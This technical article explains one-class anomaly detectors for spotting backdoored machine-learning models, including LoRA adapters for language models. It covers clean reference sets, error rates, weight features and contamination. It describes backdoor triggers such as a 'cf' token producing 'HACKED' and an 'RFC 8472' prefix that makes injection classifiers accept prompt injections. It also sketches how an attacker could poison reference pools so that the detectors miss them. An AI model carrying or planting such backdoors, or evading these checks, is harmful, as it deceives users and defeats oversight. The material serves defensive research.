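# One-class anomaly detectors for finding compromised machine-learning models

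## What a one-class detector of compromised models does

A one-class detector of compromised models is a statistical tool for finding machine-learning models that someone has secretly altered. The builder starts with a set of trusted models, called the clean reference models, and describes each with the same fixed list of numbers. From these lists, the detector learns what an unaltered model normally looks like. It then scores each new model, called the candidate, by how far it departs from that norm. A high score is a reason to investigate further. The detector is called "one-class" because it is fitted only to clean models, so the builder doesn't need any compromised models to start.

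In nearly all the published work, "compromised" means that a model has a backdoor, though the word could cover many kinds of tampering. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance.

### A backdoor, and why accuracy tests miss it

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They tampered with the training data of a network that finds and classifies U.S. traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto some pictures of stop signs and relabelled those pictures as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on the original data. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop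 sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A buyer who tests this network on held-out photographs will measure 89.3% accuracy and accept it, because none of the photographs has a yellow square on it. Compared with an honestly trained network, it is less accurate on speed-limit signs (82.9% against 88.3%) and more accurate on warning signs (93.3% against 91.0%), but a buyer who doesn't have the honest network for comparison has no reason to find those figures odd. Further training doesn't reliably remove the backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean pictures, slightly better than the honest equivalent, and 61.6% when the trigger was present.

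*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines a backdoored model by two conditions. On clean test inputs, the model must be about as accurate as a benign one. On inputs that carry the trigger, it must give the attacker's chosen answer with high probability. An accuracy test measures only the first condition, which the attacker has taken care to satisfy. Nobody can measure the second without knowing the trigger.

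Language models have the same weakness, and the suspect part is often a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that fine-tunes a large model without changing its original weights. The added weights are the product of two thin matrices. People share adapters freely through public repositories such as Hugging Face. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adapter that outputs "HACKED" whenever the text contains the token "cf" and otherwise behaves normally.

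Hidden triggers are not currently turning up outside laboratories, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year programme by the U.S. intelligence research agency IARPA. The programme tried its detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. The report does not treat this as a guarantee of safety, which is reasonable because a good backdoor is hard to see. The detection rates in this literature therefore come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves.

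### Judging a model, an input or a training set

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, distinguish three levels at which a defender can look for a backdoor, and Guo and colleagues sort defences in much the same way:

- Dataset-level detection searches the training data for planted examples.
- Input-level detection examines inputs on their way into an untrusted model and predicts which of them carry a trigger.
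- Model-level detection gives a single verdict on the finished model.

A one-class detector of compromised models inspects the model itself rather than its training data or inputs, mostly for practical reasons. Someone who downloads a model rarely gets its training data, which is why IARPA's programme concentrated on finished models. An attacker who edits the weights directly also leaves no trace in that data. Checking inputs avoids both problems but adds work every time the model is used, whereas a model needs inspecting only once.

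One objection to judging a whole model is that the verdict leaves its owner few options. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LoRAScan* that the owner of a flagged adapter must either discard it or find another defence, so a wrong flag leads to the loss of a sound adapter or to needless work. Their method keeps the adapter in service and monitors its internal activity at about 5% of the places where it attaches to the base model. On a standard set of backdoored adapters, it rejected 98.49% of the prompts containing triggers, with few errors on clean ones. It sets its threshold from clean prompts alone, so the one-class idea also works for monitoring inputs. A repository with thousands of adapters can combine the two approaches by screening every adapter at the model level and monitoring inputs only for the few that look doubtful but that somebody still wants to use.

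### Learning from clean models only, or from both kinds

Training the same network several times on the same clean data produces somewhat different weights each time, because of chance events such as the order of the examples. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (Unnervik and Marcel, 2022) proposes a one-class method that models this natural variation and treats a backdoored network as an anomaly. The method assumes nothing about the trigger's size, position or type, or about how much of the training data the attacker poisoned.

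A two-class detector is an ordinary classifier trained on clean models and on models that the defender has deliberately backdoored. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, for example, tested this approach on LoRA adapters. For each of three base models, they trained 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters, reduced each adapter to 20 numbers computed from its weights, and fitted a simple classifier. On all three base models, it correctly classified all 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters.

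The classifier got that perfect score on poisoned adapters that used the same two types of trigger, at the same poisoning rates, as those in the fitting set, and on benign adapters from tasks that the fitting set also covered. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier recognises adapters similar to those it has already seen. It did not test whether the classifier would detect a backdoor of a different design, which is the case a defender has most reason to fear.

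*TERD* (2024), a defence for image-generating diffusion models, includes a detector of each sort. One trains a small network on models labelled as benign or compromised. The other, a one-class detector, takes two measurements from a set of benign models and flags a candidate if either of its measurements exceeds the benign average by more than three standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average).

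A one-class detector has no examples of compromised models to learn from, so it can only detect that a model is unusual. A model may be unusual for harmless reasons, such as odd training data, an odd learning rate or a task nobody else tried. A two-class detector can learn to ignore these differences, provided that the simulated attacks it trains on resemble the real one.

### Who has clean models to compare with

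Only people who can get suitable clean models can use the method. Xu and colleagues envisage it being used by a marketplace that vets the models in its store, or by a customer who lacks the data or skill to train an equally good model. Hubs are well placed to use it because they hold many models of the same type. They can also give an inspector direct access to the weights, as Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*. A firm that vets its downloads can train reference models itself, but Unnervik and Marcel, who trained 30 clean networks for their study, list the computation required among the method's drawbacks.

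Regulators could do the same. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated red team or a certification body test models before anyone uses them in critical systems. Such a body could train its own reference models, which would remove most of the doubt about where they came from.

The defender in *DeBackdoor* (2025) has much less to work with. This developer must decide whether a model from an untrusted supplier is safe to use in a safety-critical system, but has only a few clean samples and cannot see the model's internals. Working alone, such a developer has nothing to compare the model with and needs a different method.

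### The steps, with an example

A hypothetical firm wants to screen 1,000 LoRA adapters from a public hub. The figures in this example are invented.

1. *Collect.* The firm assembles 100 clean adapters for the same base model. It will fit the detector to 60 of them and keep 40 back.
2. *Describe.* It computes 20 numbers, or features, from each adapter's weights. Those 20 numbers in a fixed order are the adapter's feature vector, so the fitting data amount to a table of 60 rows and 20 columns.
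3. *Score.* It fits a scoring rule to the table. The rule turns any feature vector into an anomaly score, and a higher score means a more unusual adapter.
4. *Set a threshold.* It scores the 40 adapters it kept back, the calibration set, and picks a cut-off that few of them exceed. If the firm can live with about 5% false alarms, it might let two of the 40 lie above the line. The 60 fitting adapters would be a poor guide here, since a detector tends to find the models that shaped it more normal than new ones.
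5. *Test.* It obtains some adapters with known backdoors and counts how many cross the line. These have no part in the fitting or the threshold. If they did, the detector would no longer be one-class.
6. *Follow up.* It scores the 1,000 candidates and investigates those above the line.

Models are screened first because follow-up can be slow. Reese and colleagues found that trigger inversion was the most successful approach in their programme. It works backwards from the model to a trigger that would set it off, but it takes a great deal of computing. Yu and colleagues put the time for one well-known method of this kind at over eight days for an image classifier with 250 categories. Even BARBIE, a recent detector that scores models by how their later layers behave, took more than five hours on one with 200 categories. A firm might well do this for 30 adapters, but not for 1,000.

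### Counting the errors

Two rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of compromised models it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags.

Suppose that 20 of the firm's 1,000 candidate adapters are compromised and 980 are clean, and that the detector flags 16 of the 20 and 49 of the 980. The true positive rate is 16/20, or 80%, and the false positive rate is 49/980, or 5%. Even at these rates, about three in four of the 65 alarms are false. If only 5 of the 1,000 adapters were compromised, the same rates would produce about 54 alarms, of which 4 would be correct. If none were compromised, which is plausible given what IARPA's programme found in public repositories, every alarm would be false.

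This is why small differences in the false positive rate matter so much. Yu and colleagues tested their detector of backdoored image classifiers on more than 5,000 backdoored models and report a true positive rate of 97.17% and a false positive rate of 0.95%. Those rates may well not carry over to the firm's adapters, but if they did, the detector would find about 19 of the 20 compromised ones and raise about 9 false alarms.

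Both rates change when the threshold moves. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes a detector's performance without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked compromised model scores higher than a randomly picked clean one. Suppose three clean models score 1, 2 and 4, and two compromised models score 3 and 5. The compromised model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (3 is higher than 1 and 2 but not 4, and 5 is higher than all three), so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%. An AUC below 50% means that the detector tends to score compromised models as more normal than clean ones.

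A high AUC can make a detector look better than it would be in practice. Unnervik and Marcel fitted their detector to 18 clean networks, tested it on the other 12 and on 22 backdoored ones, and got an AUC of 100%. They used AUC because they had too few networks to set some aside for choosing a threshold. Their result means that some threshold would have separated the two groups perfectly, but a defender who sees only clean networks might not have chosen one that did.

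### The assumption underneath

A one-class detector works only if compromise moves a model further from the clean models than the clean models lie from each other. Suppose a feature averages 10 across the clean adapters, with a standard deviation of 2, and the detector flags anything more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means above 16. It catches a backdoor that shifts an adapter from 10 to 18 but misses one that shifts it from 10 to 13, however harmful it is, because many clean adapters are also at 13. It might also flag a harmless adapter for an unusual task that happens to be at 17. A defender can therefore miss a backdoor either because it causes only a small shift or because the clean models vary widely.

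The assumption is not guaranteed to hold, and the evidence for it is uneven. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested how well each kind of feature separated poisoned from benign adapters on its own. A measure of how heavy-tailed the weight changes are gave an average AUC of about 98% on adapters for Llama and about 79% on adapters for Gemma. The overall size of the weight changes gave only 57% to 61%. Xu and colleagues built a one-class detector as a baseline for their two-class one. Its AUC ranged from 50% or below on some tasks to 99.98% on another.

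Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis worked best on smaller models with reference sets available, and that the mark of a backdoor became statistically insignificant in large, complex models. They also found that models nobody has attacked can develop "natural" trojans, for instance by learning to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and that an attacker can sometimes exploit these much like a planted trigger. A reference model that nobody tampered with can therefore still have the kind of weakness the detector is meant to find.

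## Assembling the clean reference models

A builder can train the clean reference models on trusted data and machines, or collect published models that appear to be clean. Training takes more resources but gives better grounds for trusting the models. Collecting takes few resources, and the collected models are more likely to resemble the candidates.

### Training reference models

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, describe a consumer protection authority that trains its own clean reference models. The authority poses as an ordinary customer of a firm that trains models to order, sends the firm a dataset and full training instructions, and checks the returned model for a backdoor. Because the authority knows the data and the instructions, it can train the reference models exactly as the firm should have trained its model.

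Berta and colleagues estimate that assembling the reference models takes about a hundred times as much computation as training a single model. The authority has to train 28 models, and the training method they recommend is slow because it keeps altering the training pictures to make them harder to classify. The authority only has to do this once, though, and can reuse the results for as long as it keeps the test task secret. If the firm trains on its own private data, the authority can't use this approach because it can't produce comparable models.

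Training on less data takes much less computation. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean models on 2% of the available data, as did Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) in *OCGEC*. These are called shadow models, which a defender trains only as examples for the detector. They tend to be inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Xu and colleagues' clean shadow models were 39.31% accurate, while the clean models they stood in for were 61.34% accurate. A detector fitted to such models might flag a candidate merely because the candidate is well trained.

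LoRA adapters are small enough that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could train hundreds for each base model.

A trained reference is only as trustworthy as what went into it, including its starting weights. Unnervik and Marcel made all 30 of their clean networks by fine-tuning the last layers of one published face-recognition network. A backdoor in that network's earlier layers could have passed to all 30, since fine-tuning left those layers unchanged. Similarly, comparing adapters with each other won't reveal a backdoor in the base model they all run on.

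### Collecting published models

Zhang, Bai and colleagues, in *BARBIE*, suggest that a platform that shares or sells models could get clean ones from trusted third parties or from its own reserves. A firm without such sources has to rely on circumstantial evidence that a model is clean. It can favour publishers with a reputation to lose, check that each file matches the publisher's original, and prefer models with documented training data. A long record of use without complaints is weaker evidence than it seems, because a well-made backdoor causes no problems that ordinary users would notice.

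IARPA's programme found no coordinated attack in public repositories, so a pool of models collected from them is more likely to contain a few compromised models than to be mostly compromised. Collecting models takes staff time rather than computing, and their training settings are often unrecorded. But the collected models vary as real producers' models do, so the firm doesn't have to guess at that variation.

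### What should vary

The reference models should differ in all the ways that legitimate candidates do, and no others. In the setup of Berta and colleagues, the authority's instructions leave the firm very little freedom, so the clean models differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The authority can't simply demand an exact copy of its own model, because parallel computing and small numerical differences make exact repetition difficult or expensive.

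Producers on a public hub choose much more for themselves, including the learning rate (the size of each training step), the number of epochs (passes through the data) and the data itself. Jiang and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of epochs and the method of setting the starting weights. Unnervik and Marcel drew a new sample of 70% of the photographs for each network.

Take again the feature that averages 10 across clean adapters, with a standard deviation of 2 and a limit three standard deviations up, at 16. The firm could get the variation wrong in either direction:

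- *Too little variation.* The firm trains every reference with the same learning rate and number of epochs, and the standard deviation comes out at 0.5. The limit is now 11.5, so the detector flags the many harmless adapters at 13.
- *Too much variation.* The firm adds extreme learning rates that nobody on the hub uses, and the standard deviation rises to 4. The limit is now 22, so a backdoored adapter at 18 passes.

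The firm can avoid both mistakes by reading the descriptions of a few hundred adapters on the hub and copying the mix of settings it finds. If about a tenth of those adapters were trained with a high learning rate, about a tenth of the reference models should be too.

### How many models the studies used

| Study | Clean models used for fitting | How the researchers made them |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,048 | Trained on 2% of the data, with different starting weights |
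| Jiang and colleagues | 2,048 | Trained on 2% of the data, with varied settings |
| Zhang and colleagues | 60 per dataset | Trained 200 per dataset and used 30% of them |
| Unnervik and Marcel | 18 | Fine-tuned from one published network |
| Berta and colleagues | 14, plus 14 poisoned | Trained to the same instructions with different seeds |

These numbers reflect each team's resources more than any known minimum. When Jiang and colleagues moved to larger networks, they cut their pool from 2,048 to 200. Unnervik and Marcel expect more networks to help but say the minimum is hard to estimate and may differ from case to case. The method of Berta and colleagues isn't strictly one-class, because it uses the 14 poisoned models to choose its threshold.

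### Fitting, calibration and test models

The builder needs clean models to fit the detector, set its threshold and measure how often the finished detector raises false alarms. No model should be used for more than one of these purposes.

The firm in the running example uses all its clean adapters for fitting and calibration, so it needs more clean adapters for the test. It can't reuse the 40 calibration adapters, because it chose the threshold so that 2 of them would score above it. Measuring the false-positive rate on them would always give 5%, whatever the rate on new adapters.

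Xu and colleagues used separate models for training, validation and testing. They trained 2,048 clean shadow models, 256 more for validation and another 256 clean models for the final test. Jiang and colleagues, however, trained their detector for up to ten epochs and used its AUC on the test models to help decide when to stop, so the AUC they report is probably somewhat too high. Calculating an AUC also requires backdoored models, which a one-class detector is not supposed to need.

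The backdoored models in their test were trained on 50% of the data, whereas the clean test models were apparently trained on 2%, like the reference models. If so, the detector could have separated the two groups by the amount of training data, without detecting any backdoors.

Copies and close relatives of a model must all go into the same part. A hub may hold the same adapter under several names, in successive versions, or with a little extra training. Suppose that 20 of the firm's 40 calibration adapters are near copies of adapters in the fitting set. The detector gives them low scores because they closely resemble the adapters it was fitted to. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate leaves two of the 40 above it, and both will come from the 20 unrelated adapters, so the rate on new adapters is nearer 2/20, or 10%. Among 980 clean candidates, that means about 98 false alarms instead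 of 49. Relatives in the test set would hide the mistake, because they would also score low.

The firm should therefore sort its adapters into families and assign whole families to each part at random. It can find exact copies by comparing file checksums and near copies by comparing weights. Two adapters don't belong to the same family just because they share a base model, since the candidates share it too. If the firm trained some references itself and collected others, each part should have the same mix of the two.

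### Backdoored models in the clean pool

Suppose that 3 of the 60 fitting adapters carry the same backdoor, which shifts the feature from 10 to 18. The other 57 still average 10, with a standard deviation of 2. Across all 60, the average becomes

(57 × 10 + 3 × 18) / 60 = 10.4,

and the standard deviation rises to about 2.6, because the three extreme values are so far from the rest. The limit of three standard deviations above the average moves from 16 to about 18.2. A candidate with the same backdoor, at 18, now passes. The detector has learned the backdoor as part of normal variation, even though 95% of the pool is clean.

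A detector that treats everything between the lowest and highest reference values as normal is even easier to spoil, because one backdoored reference at 18 is enough. Contamination of the calibration set has a similar effect. Suppose three of the 40 calibration adapters are backdoored and have the highest scores. A firm that allows two adapters above the threshold will set it above the third-highest score, and many candidates with that backdoor will then pass.

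Robust fitting limits the damage by using statistics that a few extreme values barely affect. A common choice is the median, or middle value, along with the typical distance from it. If the clean values in the example follow a bell curve, the median of all 60 values is about 10.1 and the corresponding estimate of the standard deviation is about 2.1. The limit is then about 16.5, so the detector catches a candidate at 18. The three bad references also stand out, so the firm can remove them and fit the detector again.

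Other methods have some built-in protection against bad references. Berta and colleagues score a model by its median distance from the clean references, which a few bad ones can hardly change. Jiang and colleagues use a setting that lets a chosen share of the references fall outside the boundary of normality.

Zhang and colleagues tested their detector with a contaminated pool. They let backdoored models make up 5% or 10% of the supposedly clean references and removed outliers with the modified z-score, a rule based on the median like the one above. They then tried twelve kinds of attack on each of four image datasets. Averaged over all 48 combinations, the results were:

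| Backdoored share of the references | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 97.2% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 97.4% | 3.9% |

Detection hardly suffered on average, but at 10% contamination, false alarms rose from about 24 to about 38 for 980 clean candidates. This is probably because the filter also removes unusual clean models, which makes the range of normal values too narrow. Contamination also helped some attacks more than the average suggests. One such attack uses a photographic filter as the trigger and works only on pictures from one class. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 93.3% of models attacked this way when the references were clean and 83.3% at 5% contamination.

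The same precaution didn't protect every detector. ABS, an older method that stimulates individual neurons and looks for abnormal effects, caught 96.86% of the models with a simple patch trigger on one dataset, but only 20% with 5% contamination. The backdoored models in the supposedly clean set may well have raised ABS's threshold, which had to keep false alarms on that set below 5%. On CIFAR-10, its detection rate for the same trigger barely changed.

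These results are encouraging for BARBIE, but they don't show how much the filter contributed, because Zhang and colleagues report no contaminated run without it. They also didn't test an attacker who deliberately plants models in the pool. Such an attacker could upload many adapters that share a backdoor, each just normal enough to pass the filter. If these adapters made up a large enough share of the pool, they would shift even the median.

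A firm that collects its references should therefore limit how many it takes from any one publisher. It can also score each reference against the others and examine the most unusual ones, along with any tight group of adapters that have no obvious reason to be alike. Trigger inversion is too slow for 1,000 candidates but may be practical for 100 references, which the firm has to check only once.

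## Describing each model by a vector of numbers

A detector uses only the numbers that the builder computes for each model. If a backdoored adapter has the same feature vector as a clean one, both get the same anomaly score under any scoring rule, so no threshold can separate them.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, computed 19 features from the weights of the same 34 adapters, 4 clean and 30 backdoored. The features' AUCs ranged from 52% to 100%. Lelle could identify the best feature by comparing the clean and backdoored adapters. Someone building a one-class detector has only clean models, so they must choose features on general grounds.

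### Weights, outputs and activations

Features computed from the weights require only the model file, so nobody has to run the model or guess the trigger. They also need little computation; Lelle's best feature takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor. However, a backdoor may change the weights less than ordinary differences in training do. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, suspect that a model with spare capacity can hide a trigger more easily. Among question-answering models, their detector did worse on RoBERTa than on two simpler networks.

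To get output features, an inspector sends every model the same inputs, called queries, and records the outputs. This works even when the inspector can't look inside the model, such as when it runs on a supplier's server. Computing time grows with the number of queries, and tuning the queries, as some neural detectors require, takes more time. The main risk is that none of the queries resembles the trigger.

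Lelle measured that risk on adapters that sort prompts into harmless ones and "injections", which try to smuggle in instructions. The backdoored adapters accept an injection if it begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard. Lelle put about 40 different prefixes in front of known injections and counted how often each prefix got them accepted. When the prefixes included other RFC citations, these counts separated the clean and backdoored adapters perfectly. Without any, the AUC fell to about 92%, and a threshold with no false alarms caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters.

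A second trigger, which mentioned an "admin token", was harder to find. With no related phrase on the list, the three backdoored adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031 on Lelle's main measure and a clean one scored 0.029, so the measure did not separate them. The average acceptance rate across the same prefixes worked somewhat better, at 0.4% for the clean adapter and 0.8%, 1.4% and 1.9% for the backdoored ones. A threshold carried over from the first trigger caught two of the three backdoored adapters.

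Activation features record what happens inside a model while it processes an input. To use them, the inspector needs the weights, the means to run the model, and a way to condense thousands of numbers per input. Activations can reveal processing that doesn't show in the final answer, but a backdoor's distinctive activity may appear only when the trigger is present. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) argues that activation methods often need data similar to the model's training data, which someone vetting a download rarely has.

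### Hidden units have no fixed order

The most obvious weight features are the weights themselves, in the order the file stores them. These are hard to compare across models because a network's hidden units, the elements between its input and output, are in an arbitrary order.

Two networks can compute the same function but have different weight vectors. For example, suppose a network has one input and two hidden units. The first unit multiplies the input by 3 and the second by −1, and each outputs its result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is 2 times the first unit's output plus 5 times the second's, so its weights in order are (3, −1, 2, 5). Swapping the two units gives (−1, 3, 5, 2), which produces the same output for every input, but the distance between the two vectors is √(16 + 16 + 9 + 9), or about 7.1. A layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orders,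 so two clean networks trained from different random starts will almost never have their units in matching orders.

*Sorting* removes the problem by listing each layer's weights from smallest to largest. Both versions of the small network then have (−1, 3) for the first layer and (2, 5) for the second. But sorting loses track of which weights belong together. A network that multiplied the first unit's result by 5 and the second's by 2 would have the same sorted weights but behave differently.

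*Alignment* reorders one network's units to match a reference network's as closely as possible. It keeps related weights together, but finding a good match is difficult. Jiang and colleagues instead use graph embeddings to describe a network's structure.

*Subtracting a shared base model* is possible when all the models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. Fine-tuning usually changes the network only slightly, so each hidden unit tends to keep its position and much of its function. The models' weights are therefore roughly aligned, and subtracting the base model's weights from each model's shows what its producer changed.

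Huster and colleagues tried all three with a two-class classifier. It selects the layers that best separate clean models from poisoned ones, then the 1,000 most informative individual weights, and fits a logistic regression that combines those weights into a probability that a model is poisoned. The table gives its AUC with and without sorting.

| Models | Starting weights | Without sorting | With sorting |
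|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | Random | 54% | 87% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 71% | 100% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Random | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 44% | 90% |
| MobileNet, street scenes | Pretrained | 96% | 94% |
| ResNet, street scenes | Pretrained | 100% | 80% |
| Vision transformer, street scenes | Pretrained | 98% | 81% |

Sorting made detection work for three of the four groups of models that started from random weights. It hurt detection for the groups that started from a pretrained network, where the original order carried useful information. The harm may vary. On a competition's separate test models, the sorted and unsorted versions tied at an AUC of 99% for the street-scene round, but sorting cut the AUC from 97% to 81% for question-answering models. Alignment did not reliably beat sorting.

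Subtracting the base model's weights raised the AUC from 90% to 96% on object detectors and from 90% to 97% on question-answering models. Subtraction alone doesn't change the distances between models, because it shifts them all by the same amount. It helps when a later step depends on the size of the weights, as in these experiments, where each layer's weights were divided by their standard deviation. Suppose the base weights have an overall size of 100 and fine-tuning makes a change of size 1. The fine-tuned weights must then have a size between 99 and 101, so without subtraction their size reveals very little about the change.

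Someone building a one-class detector can sort, align or subtract weights in the same way, but can't select the 1,000 most informative ones, because that requires poisoned models. The results therefore show that the weights contain evidence of backdoors, but not that a one-class detector would find it. Even the two-class version scored only 52% in a round where both the triggers and the kinds of model changed between training and testing.

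### The 20 numbers for a LoRA adapter

With a LoRA adapter, the subtraction is already done. Fine-tuning turns a weight matrix W of the base model into W + ΔW, and the adapter stores the change as a product:

ΔW = BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number such as 16. A matrix with 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns has about 12.8 million entries, but B and A together have only 114,688 at rank 16.

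An inspector should compute features from the product ΔW rather than from B and A separately. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves ΔW unchanged, so the adapter behaves the same. One of Lelle's features compares the sizes of B and A, so an attacker could use this kind of rescaling to give it almost any value without weakening the backdoor.

The singular values of ΔW are a convenient summary of it. Like any matrix, ΔW is a sum of pieces that each map one input direction to one output direction. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of these pieces in descending order, and at most r of them are above zero. Reordering the rows or columns of ΔW doesn't change them.

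Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues computed five statistics from each ΔW:

- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the Frobenius norm, or overall size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values;
- the energy share, which is σ₁ divided by the sum of the singular values;
- the spectral entropy, which is high when the singular values are similar and low when one dominates;
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of ΔW are far more extreme than the rest.

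Five statistics were computed for each of the four matrices of an attention layer (the query, key, value and output projections), giving 20 numbers in total.

To compute the spectral entropy, divide each singular value by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then take H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. For singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so

H = 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.28.

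Compare an adapter whose singular values have the same sum but are more concentrated:

| | Spread out | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 7, 1, 1, 1 |
| Largest singular value | 4 | 7 |
| Frobenius norm | 5.48 | 7.21 |
| Energy share | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Spectral entropy | 1.28 | 0.94 |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoored adapters to look like the one on the right, because a rule such as "if you see this token, output that word" is simple enough to fit in one strong direction. They found some direct evidence of this in adapters for Llama. The strongest direction in the output projection tended to point towards words like "HACK" when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, but almost never did when only 1% were.

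### Two studies with opposite results

The simple classifier of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which made no errors on its test adapters, was a logistic regression on these 20 numbers. The best kind of feature was the energy share for Qwen, the kurtosis for Llama and the entropy for Gemma, while the Frobenius norm was the weakest for all three. The same feature could be higher in poisoned adapters for one base model and lower for another. A one-class detector lacks the labels that a two-class detector uses to learn this direction, so it has to treat unusually high and low values as equally suspicious.

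Lelle found nearly the reverse. In adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the best feature was how much the Frobenius norm varied across an adapter's 196 weight changes, after adjusting for the size of each matrix. It varied more in all 30 backdoored adapters than in any of the 4 clean ones. Measures of how far one direction dominated had AUCs of 52% to 64%, although the entropy of some layers had an AUC of 92%.

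The two studies built their adapters differently, which may explain the conflict. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained their benign adapters on eight datasets, ranging from coding to question answering. Norms probably vary too much across such different tasks for a backdoor to stand out. Lelle's adapters all did the same task. Lelle also changed every layer, including the MLP blocks that follow attention. In those blocks, which the 20-number vector leaves out, the norm grew by about 2% to 3%, compared with about 0.4% to 1.4% in the attention projections.

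Lelle's result didn't carry over well to other base models either:

| Base model | Clean and backdoored adapters | AUC, variation in norm | AUC, average norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 65% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 56% | 100% |

On the larger Qwen model, the random seed affected the norms more than the backdoor did. The best of the 19 features had an AUC of 70%, and a threshold with no false alarms caught 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters.

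The 100% for Llama is weak evidence. A useless feature has a 1 in 10 chance of perfectly separating three adapters from three others in either direction, so we would expect one or two of 19 unrelated features to do it by chance. Four of Lelle's features did, but they all measure related things. The Qwen 1.5B result is much harder to explain by chance.

Output features transferred better to other models. With a threshold set on Qwen 1.5B, Lelle's prefix test correctly classified all seven adapters tried on Qwen 7B and all four on Llama. On Llama, nearly any prefix beginning with "per" triggered the backdoor, even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", so the test's list happened to include many that worked.

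A firm should at least fit a separate detector for each base model. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 adapters for three base models, the base model affected the features more than the presence of a backdoor did. Reese and colleagues found that moving a detection technique between fields, such as from images to language, took significant work.

### Backdoors and ordinary training differences

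A feature can separate clean from backdoored adapters without responding to the backdoor itself. If the researchers trained the backdoored adapters for longer, or on less data, the feature might reflect that difference instead.

Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) show in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* that this worry is realistic. In experiments that involved no backdoors, they used only the singular values of the adapter to predict how many pictures an image generator had been fine-tuned on. For datasets of 1 to 6 pictures, their average error was 0.36 pictures. When the size was 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000, they identified it correctly 92% of the time, or 87% with the Frobenius norm alone. Smaller datasets produced larger norms and singular values, probably because the model overfits a few pictures more quickly.

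The effect may be weaker in language adapters trained on thousands of examples, but the 20 numbers above include the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues don't report how long they trained the benign or poisoned adapters, and they list the tasks only for the benign ones. Differences in training length or tasks could partly explain their perfect score.

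Lelle's controls are tighter. Every adapter in the main comparison had the same rank, learning rate and 546 clean training examples, and trained for at most 200 steps. The backdoored adapters also had 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Training length therefore can't explain the separation between clean and backdoored adapters. However, the poisoned examples had wrong labels as well as a trigger, and Lelle didn't train any adapters on mislabelled examples without a trigger, so the feature may respond to contradictory labels in general, which many harmless datasets contain.

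The separation was also narrow, with the lowest backdoored adapter only about 1% above the highest clean one. Changing the rank from 16 to 32 raised the same feature by about 20% in clean adapters, so the rank-16 threshold flagged all three clean adapters at rank 32. At rank 8, it caught none of the backdoored ones. The inspector can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and use a separate threshold for each rank. But training length and dataset size are often unrecorded, and Lelle did not vary the training length or the clean dataset.

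Before relying on its features, the firm in the running example can train clean adapters for 100, 200 and 400 steps, on small and large datasets, and with a few wrong labels, then measure how much each feature changes. Features that compare singular values with each other, such as the energy share and the entropy, should be less sensitive to training length than the norm. If longer training doubled every singular value, the norm would double and these two would stay the same. Real training also changes the proportions between singular values, so the firm still has to measure the effect.

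### Scaling and reducing the features

The features in a vector have different scales. The entropy of a rank-16 adapter can't exceed 2.77, while its kurtosis might be in the dozens, so a detector that measures distances would respond mostly to the kurtosis. The usual fix is to subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation. For every feature, a scaled value of 4 then means four standard deviations above average.

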